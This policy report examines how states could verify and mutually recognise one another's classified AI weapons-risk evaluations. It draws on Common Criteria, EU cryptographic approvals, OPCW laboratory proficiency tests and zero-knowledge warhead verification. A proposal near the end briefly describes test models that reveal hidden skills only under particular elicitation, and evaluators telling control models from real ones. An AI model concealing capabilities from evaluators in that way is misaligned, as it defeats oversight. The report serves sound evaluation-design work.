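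State B should give more weight to a result that goes against the host's interests. An American warning about an American company's main product would be more convincing than one about a Chinese rival. The warning about the rival could still be true, and there is no public evidence that either government altered the Kimi K3 results.

In an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA, Marta Granados Hernández writes that governments do not want to depend on companies' claims or on classified US assessments. She cites no evidence for this, but the concern is reasonable. The American government has a large stake in its AI industry, has created a classified process for cyber tests and has restricted what its testing centre publishes. A foreign government that relied on its assessments could lose access to them without warning or explanation. Granados Hernández also notes that Germany, Brazil, Israel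 and China have set up AI institutes since the network began, though they may have had other reasons.

Britain has shown that an ally can obtain its own evidence. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the British institute test models without safeguards, unreleased versions of its protective systems and internal policy guidance so it could look for ways to misuse the models in biology. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses before GPT-5 was released, and OpenAI fixed them all. This work tested safeguards and did not replace a full capability test, but Britain did not have to rely on an American assessment. Few other governments have comparable access and staff.

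### Is it any different from sharing intelligence?

A host government could argue that allies already act on intelligence they cannot check. An intelligence agency may warn a partner about a planned attack without naming its source, and the partner may still arrest suspects or close an airport. A partner that accepts such warnings could seem inconsistent if it rejected the result of a classified AI test because no foreign assessor watched it.

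The argument is strongest for close allies. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that the institute's partnership with the American government was "very robust". CEPA attributes this to Britain's membership of Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group that also includes Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Officials who have exchanged secrets for years know something about each other's standards and can ask follow-up questions in private.

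But state B can act on a warning with less proof than it should demand before relaxing its precautions because of a pass. Acting on a false warning may delay a useful product, while acting on a false pass may let in a model that helps someone make a weapon. Bradley could even imagine governments sharing warnings with China about catastrophic risks, such as a model that could help build a biological weapon. It is much harder to imagine China accepting a secret American assurance that an American model is safe.

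Allies can also learn from experience which intelligence to trust, because events confirm some reports and contradict others, and a partner may have sources of its own. However, a dangerous model that wrongly passed a test might go undetected for years, because most people with access to it would never try to make a weapon. If nothing happened, state B could not tell whether the test was good or the state had been lucky.

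A regulator also has duties that an intelligence service does not. It may have to give a company reasons for a decision and defend them in court, which is difficult if the evidence is another government's secret. It must treat similar companies alike. If state B accepted a classified pass from an ally, a company from another country could ask why its own government's classified pass did not count.

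The comparison with intelligence therefore supports private exchanges between governments that know each other well. It gives much less support to mutual recognition among dozens of countries, because many members have never shared a secret with the host and could not judge its record.

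## Have allies ever audited one another's secret or controlled work?

Allied governments have formally checked one another's security testing for more than 20 years. Two schemes publish enough of their rules to show how this works. In the scheme for commercial IT security products, foreign experts watch a certification body review a laboratory's work. In the scheme for encryption products that protect classified information in the European Union, a second government evaluates the product again.

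### Watching the certifier

The Common Criteria are published rules for testing the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. A laboratory tests the product, then a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. Member countries of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement accept one another's certificates. They include South Korea, Sweden, Turkey and the United States, so the arrangement extends beyond NATO.

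Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, a country that wants other members to recognise its certificates must first let foreign experts watch its certification body at work. *Conducting Shadow Certifications* (2020) sets out the procedure. At least two experts visit for up to two weeks. Each must have worked as a certifier for two years and know how their own country accredits laboratories. Other members can ask to send observers, but the host must confirm that it can accommodate a party of more than four. The host country pays for the team even if the country fails the assessment.

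These visitors are certifiers who do the same job as the certifier they examine, while ordinary peer evaluators may have no background in the relevant field.

The visitors can see all the evaluation documents the certification body used to oversee the test, and can sit in on its meetings with the laboratory. They read the laboratory's technical reports, the certifier's comments on them, and the records of any problems and how the staff resolved them. If the laboratory recorded its effort, the visitors compare that with its work plan. The host must keep records for at least five years, detailed enough to trace the course of each certification.

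However, the visitors judge only whether the certifier had good enough evidence and used it properly. They do not check the laboratory's work themselves, because its accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025 is supposed to cover that. If the laboratory won't let them in, the certification body tries to hold the meeting at its own offices.

Before an accredited laboratory can do this work, the certification body must also license or approve it. The body must set its own requirements for security and technical competence. Under the procedure, "a mere reference to ISO/IEC 17025" in the licensing policy is not enough. If IT security specialists need this extra check, state A's AI evaluator probably does too.

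The certification body can itself hold civilian accreditation. According to FMV, Sweden's defence procurement agency, the civilian agency Swedac accredited the country's IT security certifier, CSEC, in 2008 and still oversees it regularly. Foreign visitors may use the results of such an accreditation in their own review, so they do not have to repeat the whole check of how the certifier is run.

### Choosing what to show

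The host offers at least two evaluations, and the visitors choose one after reading a short description of each. The evaluation need not be finished, but the laboratory must have received and analysed most of the evidence. If the chosen evaluation does not show enough of the certifier's work, the visitors can ask for information from another one.

This lets the host keep its most sensitive products out of the review, but it also lets the host offer its two best cases. A good result therefore shows that the certifier can do good work, but is weaker evidence that it usually does.

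If a document still contains information that the host cannot share, the host must provide what the visitors need in another form, such as a redacted copy. The host also arranges non-disclosure agreements before the visit. The procedure does not require visitors to hold security clearances.

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement advises against splitting a group of visitors when only some of them may enter part of the building. The host must instead provide a private room outside the restricted area where the visitors can see records and interview staff. An AI evaluator could easily do the same if the law allowed it to take the records out of the secure area.

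The host must also explain in writing how its national laws affect its evaluations. State A could do the same for AI testing by listing which records its secrecy and export laws would keep from a foreign assessor, so that state B would know about the gaps before the visit. But Common Criteria applicants must also declare that no law would frustrate the arrangement, and state A might find it hard to sign such a declaration.

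After the visit, the team reports whether the certification body complies, complies on condition that it fixes certain problems, or does not comply. If the team is divided, the report includes both majority and minority opinions. The host has 30 days to propose corrections and six months to make them. The members then have 75 days to vote, and admission must be unanimous.

A single member can therefore keep an applicant out. In an AI arrangement with the same rule, the United States could block China for political reasons however good China's evaluators were, and China could likewise block an American ally that applied later. Unanimity may help preserve trust among members, but the public would learn little from a rejection about the quality of a country's testing.

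### Where recognition stops

The Common Criteria grade how thoroughly a product is tested, from Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) 1 to EAL 7. According to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's information security agency (BSI), members recognise one another's results only up to EAL 2 or the requirements of a collaborative Protection Profile, an internationally agreed specification for testing a type of product. Transitional rules allow EAL 4.

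If a German laboratory tests a product beyond the limit, other members recognise the result only up to that limit. Higher levels involve closer study of the product's design, so a foreign government would rely more on the laboratory's judgement.

An AI arrangement could similarly recognise only certain types of evidence. State B might accept state A's scores on an automated test, but not its judgement of whether a model with those scores would give meaningful help with a weapon.

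European governments have also had agreements to recognise one another's IT security certificates since March 1998. The first had 11 signatories, including Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland, according to BSI's *European recognition of Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC)/Common Criteria (CC) certificates*. Its replacement, SOG-IS (1999), required laboratories and certifiers to use "agreed and publicly available" criteria. A member could decline to recognise a certificate for a particular application because of legislative or administrative provisions, but still had to recognise it for other uses.

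Around 2000, Australia's signals intelligence agency, DSD, automatically recognised appropriate foreign certificates issued under the arrangement it had joined. But *Evaluated Products*, its guidance for government users, warned that DSD would need to review foreign-tested cryptographic products itself before Australian agencies used them.

State B could make the same distinction for AI. It might accept state A's report when a company wants to sell a model to the public, but run its own tests before a government biology laboratory uses the model. However, the Australian approach suits encryption better than AI, because the government's own use of encryption is usually more sensitive than public sale. With AI, public sale may be more dangerous, because anyone could then use the model.

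### A second government evaluates the product

The European Union requires two evaluations, not just a review of paperwork, for encryption products that protect its classified information. Under the Council of the European Union's *IA Security Policy on the Approval and Withdrawal process for Cryptographic Products* (2026), one member state first evaluates and approves the product. A second authority, which must be "appropriately qualified", then evaluates it too and recommends whether the EU should approve it.

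The Council of the European Union's *List of approved cryptographic products (LACP) for protecting EU Classified Information (EUCI)* (2026) had 59 entries in January. Each names two evaluators, always from different countries. All the second evaluators came from five of the EU's 27 members:

| Country of second evaluator | Entries |
|---|---|
| Netherlands | 19 |
| Germany | 15 |
| France | 12 |
| Italy | 8 |
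| Sweden | 5 |

The highest security level on the list covers information up to EU Secret. Only Dutch, German and Italian authorities had done second evaluations for that level. Few governments appear to have both the skills and the standing to do this work, even in a union with common security rules.

In 20 of the 59 entries, one evaluator was German and the other Dutch. Repeated cooperation gives two agencies a good chance to learn each other's standards. It could also make them reluctant to fail each other's products, because each will need the other's approval again. The list includes only products that passed, so it is not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

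Unlike the two evaluators, the other member states by default get only the letter recommending approval, though they can ask for the evaluation report. They can comment or ask for more time during two rounds of consultation, each lasting two weeks. A government that objects must give specific reasons and say what could resolve the objection. The Council's secretariat then tries to mediate.

The public gets a list entry with the product's name, the two evaluators and the approval date. Under the 2026 policy, the entry must also include the versions covered and when the home country plans to review the product. AI developers often publish more than this about their tests, but readers can at least see which second government checked the product.

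The EU puts a product on a classified list instead of the public one if it is for a special purpose or its home country requires secrecy. The EU also classifies the papers behind decisions on special-purpose products. Temporary approvals for urgent operational needs appear on neither list.

The evaluation methods may also be secret. The Council of the European Union's *Information Assurance Policy on Cryptography* (2023) sets out how strong a product must be for each level of classified information, but the Council has declassified only the introduction. The Common Criteria scheme relies on public rules, but the EU example shows that a small group of governments can work from shared rules that the public cannot see. State B could join such an arrangement for AI only if the members trusted it with the rules.

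### Updates, withdrawals and Brexit

EU approvals apply to specific versions of a product, so updates may need separate approval, a problem AI regulators would recognise. The Council approved a German security gateway in June 2021, two patches for it in September 2022, and a later patch in June 2024. Some newer approvals cover whole families of versions, such as every release whose number starts with 3.6.

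A second government could not repeat a full evaluation every time a developer changed an AI model, so it would need a rule for which changes require a new test. Approving a whole family of models would save work, but a small change to a model's safeguards or tools could affect weapons risk more than the release of a new version.

The home country keeps most of the control after approval. Normally, only its authority can ask the EU to shorten or end an approval, and when it does so on urgent security grounds, it alone assesses the risk. The Council's security committee can recommend a change in exceptional cases, but must first consult the home country. This arrangement would be weak for AI if state A wanted to protect a successful exporter. State B should be able to suspend its own acceptance without waiting for state A.

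Britain's departure from the EU shows that an approval can also depend on membership. The Council of the European Union's 2018 *List of Approved Cryptographic Products with completed Second-Party Evaluation* included HANNIBAL, a British telephone encryptor that British and French authorities had evaluated. In the 2020 edition, the Council announced that some approvals would end with the Brexit transition period, and the January 2026 list names no British evaluator. Leaving the EU did not itself make any equipment less secure, and a country that relied on a foreign AI test could likewise lose it for reasons unrelated to the test's quality.

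### Trust, access and recognition

The table compares these schemes with the ordinary peer evaluation of accreditation bodies.

| Scheme | Trust between the parties | What the outsider examines | Who accepts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accreditation | Membership of the arrangement, with no security ties needed | Sample assessments and files, possibly from other fields | Members, where law or contract provides for it |
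| Common Criteria | Unanimous vote to admit each country that issues certificates | The certifier's records of a test that the host offered | All members, up to a set level of testing |
| EU encryption, general use | Common security rules and frequent cooperation | The product itself | EU bodies and member states, for EU classified information |
| EU encryption, special use | The same, with classified decision papers | The product itself | The same group, for a defined use |
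| Australian review of foreign encryption, around 2000 | Recognition of the foreign certificate, but not full reliance on it | The product's suitability for government use | Australian government agencies |

The EU scheme combines deep access with fairly broad recognition, even though governments share their closest secrets with few partners. It can do this because one qualified country checks the product on behalf of all the others, so the home country has to open the product to one foreign authority instead of 26.

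AI testing could work the same way. A state that would never admit assessors from 20 countries might admit one from a close ally, and the other countries could rely on that ally's report. They would have to trust the ally as well as the state being assessed, but finding one country they all trust might be easier than persuading the state to admit assessors from all of them.

These schemes also depend on specialists. The Common Criteria visitors are experienced certifiers, and the second EU evaluator must have recognised expertise in encryption. An AI scheme that chose its visitors mainly for their nationality or security clearance would lose much of the benefit of such expertise.

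### When the secret is in the test

In IT security testing, the most sensitive information is often in the product. A laboratory may study a company's confidential designs, but it uses public methods to do so. The host can remove design details from a report and still let a foreign visitor see whether the laboratory followed the methods.

In AI tests for weapons risk, the tasks and answer keys are secret, even though the model may already be on sale. If state A removes the tasks and answer keys from its records, a foreign assessor loses much of what they would need to judge the test. The table shows how the main Common Criteria records would apply to these tests.

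| Common Criteria record | AI equivalent | What would remain without the sensitive parts |
|---|---|---|
| Work plan and effort figures | Test plan and hours spent on elicitation | Most of its value |
| Description of the product and its security claims | Model version, safeguards and the harm tested | Most of its value, if the developer agrees |
| Technical report | Tasks, answers, scores and reasoning | Scores and general methods, but little evidence that the tasks were good |
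| Reports of problems | Software faults, refusals and grading errors | Often enough to show how the staff responded |
| Reviewer's comments and meeting minutes | Challenges to the evaluator's conclusion | Evidence that someone challenged it, but perhaps not why |

State A could disclose the effort figures, such as the number of attempts and the hours spent, without revealing a single weapons-related question.

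State A would also need a separate reviewer whose work the visitors could observe. In the Common Criteria scheme, a certification body reviews each laboratory's evaluation before issuing a certificate. If state A's evaluator only reports its own conclusion, the visitors would have no reviewer's comments to read. The clearinghouse that Garcia and Siegel Singh want for the United States could serve as the reviewer if it examined individual tests as well as accrediting auditors.

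State A might choose an old test as the sample case. This would work well for questions kept secret only so that models cannot learn the answers. Once the evaluator has replaced those questions, showing them does little harm, and the visitors can still find careless work in the records. But old instructions for a biological weapon are still dangerous, and nuclear design information stays protected after a test goes out of use. For those subjects, state A would probably offer a proxy task or an unrelated test, and the visitors would learn less about the work that worries them most.

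The EU's approach avoids part of this problem because the second country evaluates the product itself. That country could test the same AI model with its own specialists and tasks, so neither government would have to show the other its tasks.

Britain and the United States came close to this when they tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in 2024. The EU scheme goes further because a product must pass a second evaluation before approval, and for general-purpose products the public can see who carried out that evaluation. AI developers could agree to a similar rule by contract, or a regulator could make it a condition of sale.

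Separate tasks would also help keep the two countries' errors independent, though less so if both relied on the same few experts. If the countries disagreed, each might be unable to explain its conclusion without revealing secrets, whereas an encryption evaluator can often point to a specific flaw.

This approach would be most practical for biology, where many countries have qualified scientists, and hardest for nuclear weapon design. France has been the only EU member with its own nuclear weapons since Brexit, so it would be the obvious choice for a second evaluation of an American model's nuclear weapon risk. France could use its own knowledge without seeing any American Restricted Data, but its questions would probably be just as secret, and the other 26 members would have to trust its conclusion.

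## How do rival states check chemical weapons laboratories and sites?

Defence laboratories in the United States, Russia, China and Iran all belong to one network for analysing suspected chemical weapons samples. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the network under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The network is the closest precedent for the problem facing state A and state B, because its members include open rivals and many of its laboratories probably do other work they would not show to a foreigner.

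### How a laboratory qualifies

A laboratory that wants to analyse real samples for the OPCW first needs accreditation from an internationally recognised body, normally to ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation must cover the analysis of chemical warfare agents and related compounds.

The laboratory must also do well in the OPCW's proficiency tests, in which it analyses samples without knowing what the organiser has put in them. According to the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026), it must have taken part in at least three of the last five tests. Its three latest grades must all be As, or two As and a B. The OPCW's director-general can then designate the laboratory, which makes it eligible to receive real samples.

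The tests have had much the same basic rules since 1997. Under the OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), a laboratory has 15 days after the samples arrive to report its findings. It must identify each chemical by at least two different techniques, describe its methods and attach all the supporting data. If it reports a chemical that is not in the sample and could not have formed there, it fails the whole test. In a real investigation, the same mistake could lead to a false accusation against a government.

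A laboratory gains a point for each chemical it identifies and loses one for each it misses. In a test with seven chemicals, a laboratory that finds them all scores seven and gets an A. A laboratory that finds six gains six points and loses one, so it scores five and gets a B. Finding four gives a score of one and a C, while finding three gives a negative score and a D. The grades, which OPCW (1997) set out in a separate decision, make it possible to compare results from tests with different numbers of chemicals.

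Any laboratory in a member state may try to qualify. OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* describes an introductory test for newcomers and a programme that pairs laboratories to exchange staff. The OPCW separately designates laboratories for biomedical samples, such as blood plasma and urine. An Australian defence scientist said in Defence Connect's *DST pursues technology to eliminate chemical weapons* that a laboratory needs to pass two consecutive annual tests to gain the biomedical designation, and loses it if it fails a later one.

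### Grades, failures and suspensions

The OPCW's 58th proficiency test on environmental samples ran from October 2025 to March 2026. Of the 25 laboratories that took part for a grade, 12 earned an A, eight a B, three a C and two a D (OPCW, 2026). Those with an A included Livermore in the United States, Porton Down in Britain, two laboratories in Russia, two in China and one in Iran.

A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven chemicals but still got a D because its data did not adequately support any of the identifications. State B could hold an AI evaluator to a similar standard, giving no credit for a correct verdict unless the evaluator's transcripts and records supported it.

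A laboratory that makes a mistake in a test must explain the cause to the OPCW and describe what it has done about it before it can take part in the next one. If its results fall below the standard, the OPCW may suspend or withdraw its designation, and in either case sends it no more real samples. Under the OPCW's *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (2015), a designated laboratory loses its status if it does not take part in a test or help run one every year, so it cannot avoid a bad grade by staying away.

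In March 2026, the OPCW had 29 designated laboratories in 24 countries to analyse environmental samples, but had temporarily suspended four of them. It publishes each laboratory's grades by name, and the suspended four are presumably the laboratories whose latest grades fell short of the standard, one each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania. State B has no comparable record for any AI evaluator.

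More than half of the 24 countries are in Europe and none is in Africa, though laboratories in South Africa and Nigeria each earned a B in the 58th test. If an AI scheme set equally demanding tests, few countries might qualify at first, and the rest would have to rely on those that did.

### Rivals who mark each other's work

The OPCW organises the tests, but designated laboratories volunteer to prepare the samples and mark the results. A South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples for the 58th test and a Spanish one marked the results.

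Laboratories that help prepare the tests can also be rivals of the laboratories that take them. Porton Down helped to design, prepare and ship the samples for the 56th test, according to WiredGov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. Both Russian laboratories, one of them military, and China's Research Institute of Chemical Defence each earned an A in that test.

The OPCW (2025) then scheduled the Chinese institute to mark the 59th test and Livermore to mark the 60th. For a biomedical test in 2026, it assigned Porton Down to prepare the samples and a laboratory at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences to mark the results. A Chinese institute can mark the answers that Livermore sends to the OPCW, even though Chinese citizens are normally banned from Livermore's restricted areas.

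A marker could still be biased or careless, but the rules offer some protection. The OPCW must check the samples and the marking before it draws conclusions about any laboratory. It also lets participants comment on their grades. In the 58th test, they discussed the preliminary results at a meeting in the Netherlands and online, then had two weeks to respond. The results list a code number for each participant, which would let the marker grade answers without knowing whose they were.

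Laboratories that help run the OPCW's proficiency tests receive an automatic A if their work meets the requirements. Only one of their latest three grades can be an automatic A, so they can't keep their status just by marking other laboratories' work. The OPCW also needs outside approval, and the Dutch accreditation body has accredited its laboratory to ISO/IEC 17043, the standard for organisations that run proficiency tests.

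### What happens to a real sample

When the OPCW has a real sample to analyse, it gives the sample a new code and sends portions to two designated laboratories, as the head of Türkiye's laboratory explained in a conference presentation (Bekiroğlu Ataş (2024), in *Operational Requirements, Criteria and Analysis Strategy for an OPCW-Designated Laboratory*). The OPCW therefore does not rely on past grades alone. Neither laboratory can decide the outcome on its own, and if they disagree, the OPCW knows something is wrong.

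Each laboratory receives three containers with nothing to show which is which, according to LLNL's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*. One holds the real sample, one is a control to which the OPCW has added known chemicals, and one is a blank. A laboratory that misses the chemicals in the control may also have missed something in the real sample. If a laboratory finds a weapon agent in the blank, it has probably contaminated the material or misread its data.

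The control and blank samples check the laboratory's work on actual cases. Proficiency tests show how well it performs when its reputation is at stake, and when its best staff may have worked late for two weeks. The laboratory does not know which container holds the control, so it cannot easily take less care over an ordinary case.

The OPCW does not disclose which laboratories work on a particular case, and all of them must sign confidentiality agreements. This protects them from political pressure. However, governments can check laboratories' proficiency test grades but cannot find out which laboratories analysed a disputed sample, so they have to trust the OPCW's choice. Since 2016, good work on real samples has been able to count as an A in the next proficiency test, which spares busy laboratories some extra work.

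### Why nobody has to watch

The OPCW can grade a Russian military laboratory without sending anyone inside because it knows what is in the test samples. If the laboratory reports the right chemicals and supplies good data, the OPCW has direct evidence of its skill, and watching the staff at work would add little.

The methods are also widely known. Laboratories can describe their instruments and attach their measurements without revealing military secrets, and the judging criteria are public. The OPCW supplied the samples, so a laboratory's answers don't reveal anything about its other work.

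In a real investigation, OPCW inspectors also collect the material, and the laboratory only has to report what it contains. An American laboratory can identify a chemical in a soil sample without revealing what the United States knows about foreign chemical weapons programmes.

Assessors still have to visit the laboratory, because the OPCW requires accreditation as well as good test grades. In the United States, the accreditation body A2LA has a programme for laboratories that identify biological and chemical threat agents, which must meet ISO/IEC 17025 and an extra set of requirements, R231. A2LA does not mention security clearances for assessors in its public description of the programme, but it provides R231 only on request, so it is unclear whether assessors need them. This may depend on the site, since a private laboratory may have no classified material, while a military one may admit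 only cleared or escorted visitors.

Outside auditors enter some military laboratories. A mobile US Army laboratory that works on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards was audited externally to gain accreditation for air monitoring. The auditors made four observations, compared with an average of about 20 for a first accreditation, and the laboratory addressed them within 30 days. It was then subject to yearly audits. The US Army did not name the accreditation body or say whether the auditors had security clearances.

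The international network therefore does not need foreign visits to these laboratories, as long as the host country's own assessors can enter them. State A could divide the work in the same way for AI, with its own assessors reading the secret files and an international body setting the tests.

### Foreign inspectors on site

Other parts of the Chemical Weapons Convention do require states to let foreigners into sensitive places. OPCW inspectors visit chemical plants and storage sites to check governments' declarations.

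The host country knows in advance who might come, and it can refuse a particular inspector without refusing inspection altogether. The OPCW must send every member the names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications of its proposed inspectors, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Each government then has 30 days to say in writing whether it accepts each person, according to the copy in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

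Approving a list of assessors in advance would suit AI testing better than vetting them one visit at a time. State A could approve 30 assessors from several countries, and the international body could choose among them when a visit was due. Export controls would still apply, but lawyers could arrange the licences before the visit. State B would need to see how many people state A had refused, since accepting only allies' assessors would defeat the purpose.

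Once inspectors arrive, the host can use managed access to protect secrets unrelated to the inspection. For example, it might cover a control panel that reveals a commercial process but let the inspectors examine the tank beside it. The two sides discuss some of the details on the day. NACWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for Indian officials who escort inspectors, describes a briefing before the inspection at which the host explains any limits on access and how to treat confidential information.

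The Convention's annex on protecting such information is as binding as the main treaty, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The confidentiality declarations that accreditation assessors sign do not have that status, so state A would have better legal protection if it opened its AI tests under a treaty.

The Convention's strongest right of entry is the challenge inspection. A member that suspects another of breaking the rules can request an inspection of any facility or location under the other's jurisdiction, declared or not (vLex's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*). The treaty also provides for an observer representing the requesting government or a third country, according to FAS.

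An AI treaty could give state B the same right to request an inspection if it suspected that state A had suppressed a warning about a dangerous model. State B might hesitate to use it, because a request would amount to a public accusation. The observer might be more useful, because state B could send its own specialist with an international team and learn firsthand which rooms and records the team could not see.

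Managed access is less promising for judging the quality of an AI test. A chemical inspector usually wants to know whether a site is making or hiding something forbidden, and the host can often answer that without revealing its other secrets. An AI assessor must judge the secret test questions themselves, and can't do so if state A hides them. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have a similar difficulty, because they need to identify an object whose design is secret.

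### Biology has no equivalent

The Biological Weapons Convention has no organisation to inspect sites or designate laboratories. Its members were still arguing about this in August 2026, when a working group on strengthening the treaty went through several drafts of its final report. One headline in CBW Events' *Documents published in August 2026* (2026) refers to disagreements over verification and financing.

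The UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of biological weapons, and laboratories prepare for this work through exercises that let them find their own mistakes. These exercises give other governments less assurance than the chemical system does, because no treaty body uses the results to decide which laboratories are good enough.

The OPCW has been developing tests for biological toxins (poisons made by living things). It held seven exercises and one trial test between 2016 and 2024. A second trial, focused on a single toxin, ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Participation was voluntary and did not count towards designation. The OPCW (2026) described the trial as another step towards an official test.

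A decade of work had therefore not yet produced an official test for toxins, a field close to the OPCW's own, even though the OPCW already had the staff, the laboratories and a treaty. Governments may likewise be slow to agree on how to grade AI evaluators. Toxins are also an easier subject than living organisms, which can grow and change.

### A proficiency test for AI evaluators

The joint exercises run by the AI institutes' network, NAAIMES, are a start, but the institutes tested ordinary models whose full abilities nobody knew. A proficiency test would need models with abilities that the organiser had deliberately given them.

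The organiser could invent a harmless skill, such as solving puzzles in a made-up language, and train several small models to have it. Some would show the skill only when the evaluator asked in a certain way or gave them enough attempts. The organiser would also include models without the skill as blanks. Each evaluator would receive the models under code numbers and have to report by a deadline which ones had the skill, attaching its prompts and transcripts. Finding the skill in a blank would count as a false positive.

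A second part could test marking. The organiser would hide some faults in a set of finished transcripts and send the same set to every evaluator, who would have to find the faults. For example, a software error might have stopped a model before it finished, or an automated grader might have accepted a wrong answer.

None of this would require state A to reveal a secret question, and export control should rarely be a problem, because the skill would be harmless. The test would directly examine elicitation, grading and record-keeping. The organiser would know whether the staff had found the skill, whereas an assessor reading a log of prompts can only estimate whether they tried hard enough.

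The grades would also give state B some evidence about detection rates, though only for the invented skill. Suppose each test contains seven models with a hidden skill and uses the OPCW's grades, with an A for finding all seven and a B for missing one. The table shows how often evaluators of different quality would do well, assuming they report no false positives and each model is an independent trial.

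| Share of hidden skills that the evaluator finds | Chance of an A or B in one test | Chance of meeting the OPCW standard over three tests |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.8% | about 98% |
| 90% | 85% | about 36% |
| 60% | 16% | less than 0.1% |

The OPCW's standard would almost always exclude the weakest of the three evaluators, and it would exclude the one with a 90 percent detection rate nearly two-thirds of the time. Chemists can meet such a standard because their methods are mature. In the 58th test, 20 of the 25 graded laboratories earned an A or B. An AI scheme might have to start with an easier standard. If it accepted any mixture of As and Bs over three tests, the evaluator with a 90 percent detection rate would qualify about 61 percent of the time, and the one with a 60 percent rate about 0.4 percent of the time.

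### What a good grade would leave unproved

A chemist uses the same skill on a test sample as on a real one. But the AI evaluator in state A might be excellent at finding an AI model's hidden puzzle skills and still write poor questions about biological weapons. A harmless test would not check what its staff know about weapons.

The organiser could get closer by using unclassified biology, with help from scientists in several countries. For nuclear weapon design, it would have to know the secret answers before it could mark anyone else's answers. Under current American law, a body with members from dozens of countries could not hold that information, and it would probably not be allowed to hold other nuclear powers' secrets either.

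OPCW laboratories also answer a simpler question. They report whether a chemical is present, and the test organiser knows whether they are right. The organiser of an AI test could not put a known amount of "meaningful help" into a model, and so could not grade the evaluator's final judgement.

A good test grade in spring would not prove that the staff worked equally hard on a particular model in autumn. The OPCW deals with this problem by adding control and blank samples to real cases. An organiser of AI tests could similarly send a prepared model alongside the real one, but evaluators might soon tell them apart. A small test model would look weak beside a leading commercial model, and evaluators could often recognise a well-known model from its style or by asking it what it was. The developer could help by making a control from its own model, if it was willing to pay for the work and had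 no stake in the result.

Two evaluators in different countries could test the same model, each with its own secret tasks. This would be easier than dividing a soil sample between laboratories, because copies of a model are identical, while portions of a sample may differ. The international body would choose both evaluators, as the OPCW chooses laboratories, so that state A could not pick a friendly partner.

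State A could still change the result. A designated laboratory sends its analysis of a real sample to the OPCW, which already holds the other laboratory's answer. But State A's evaluator reports to its own government, whose officials could change a warning to a pass before anyone abroad saw it. Good grades would make this more tempting, because other countries would be more willing to believe the report. To prevent this, the evaluator would have to send its conclusion to the international body and its government at the same time, but a host with a classified process is unlikely to accept that.

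The grades would not be evidence about the developer either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, complained that outsiders could not verify whether AI companies carried out their own safety frameworks or whether the frameworks worked. Even an evaluator with perfect grades could not verify this if the developer supplied a different version of the model from the one it sold.

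## Can a test be checked without revealing its content?

Nuclear arms control specialists faced a similar problem long before anyone tested AI models for weapons risk. If two countries agree to dismantle some warheads, an inspector needs to know that the objects arriving at the dismantling plant are real warheads, not dummies. But the owner can't let the inspector look inside or keep detailed measurements, because either could reveal the design.

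### Why neither side trusts the box

One answer is an information barrier, a device that measures an object, analyses the data and shows the inspector only whether the object passed, perhaps with a green or red light.

Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspector could use such a device to extract secret data, while the owner could rig it so that a harmless object looks like a warhead. The owner therefore worries that a device supplied by the inspector contains a hidden transmitter, and the inspector worries that one supplied by the owner will show a green light for any object.

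Letting both sides examine the equipment helps when the equipment is simple. The Open Skies Treaty let a country inspect a foreign surveillance aircraft before it flew overhead, to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). An information barrier contains electronics and software, which offer many more places to hide something. Glaser, Barak and Goldston argue in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and may reduce confidence in future treaties.

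State B would have the same worry about a computer in state A that reported only "passed".

### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Nature, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method meant to avoid recording the secret at all. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Here, the claim is that two objects are identical.

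Detectors behind the object count how many neutrons from a beam pass through it. The pattern of counts would reveal the design, so the owner secretly loads each detector with a starting count that cancels the pattern. Suppose a detector would count 1,000 with nothing in front of it. If a real warhead lets 400 through at one point, the owner loads that detector with 600. If the warhead lets 700 through at another point, the owner loads 300. Every detector then reads about 1,000, which the inspector already expected, so the readings reveal nothing about the design. A dummy that let through different numbers would leave an uneven pattern.

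Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out how an inspection could work:

1. The two sides choose a reference warhead that the inspector has good reason to think is real, such as one taken from a missile of the inspector's choice.
2. The owner privately prepares one set of detectors for the reference warhead and one for each object under inspection.
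3. The inspector decides at random which set goes with which object.
4. Both sides monitor the neutron beam with their own instruments.
5. They count the results together. Apart from random variation, every detector should show the agreed total.

The random choice stops the owner from pairing a dummy with detectors prepared to match it. With one real warhead and one dummy, a cheating owner has about an even chance of passing the first round. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five. Cheating is also risky for the owner, because a mismatch leaves a pattern that may reveal something about the objects.

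Philippe and colleagues tested the idea with blocks of aluminium and steel instead of warheads. They could confirm a match and detect objects that differed significantly. Their detectors record neutrons as bubbles in a liquid and contain no electronics to tamper with. However, they used only one beam energy and viewed the objects from only one direction. Real warheads of the same type may vary slightly. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), which simulated a related method, recommended studying how such variation affects secrecy and accuracy.

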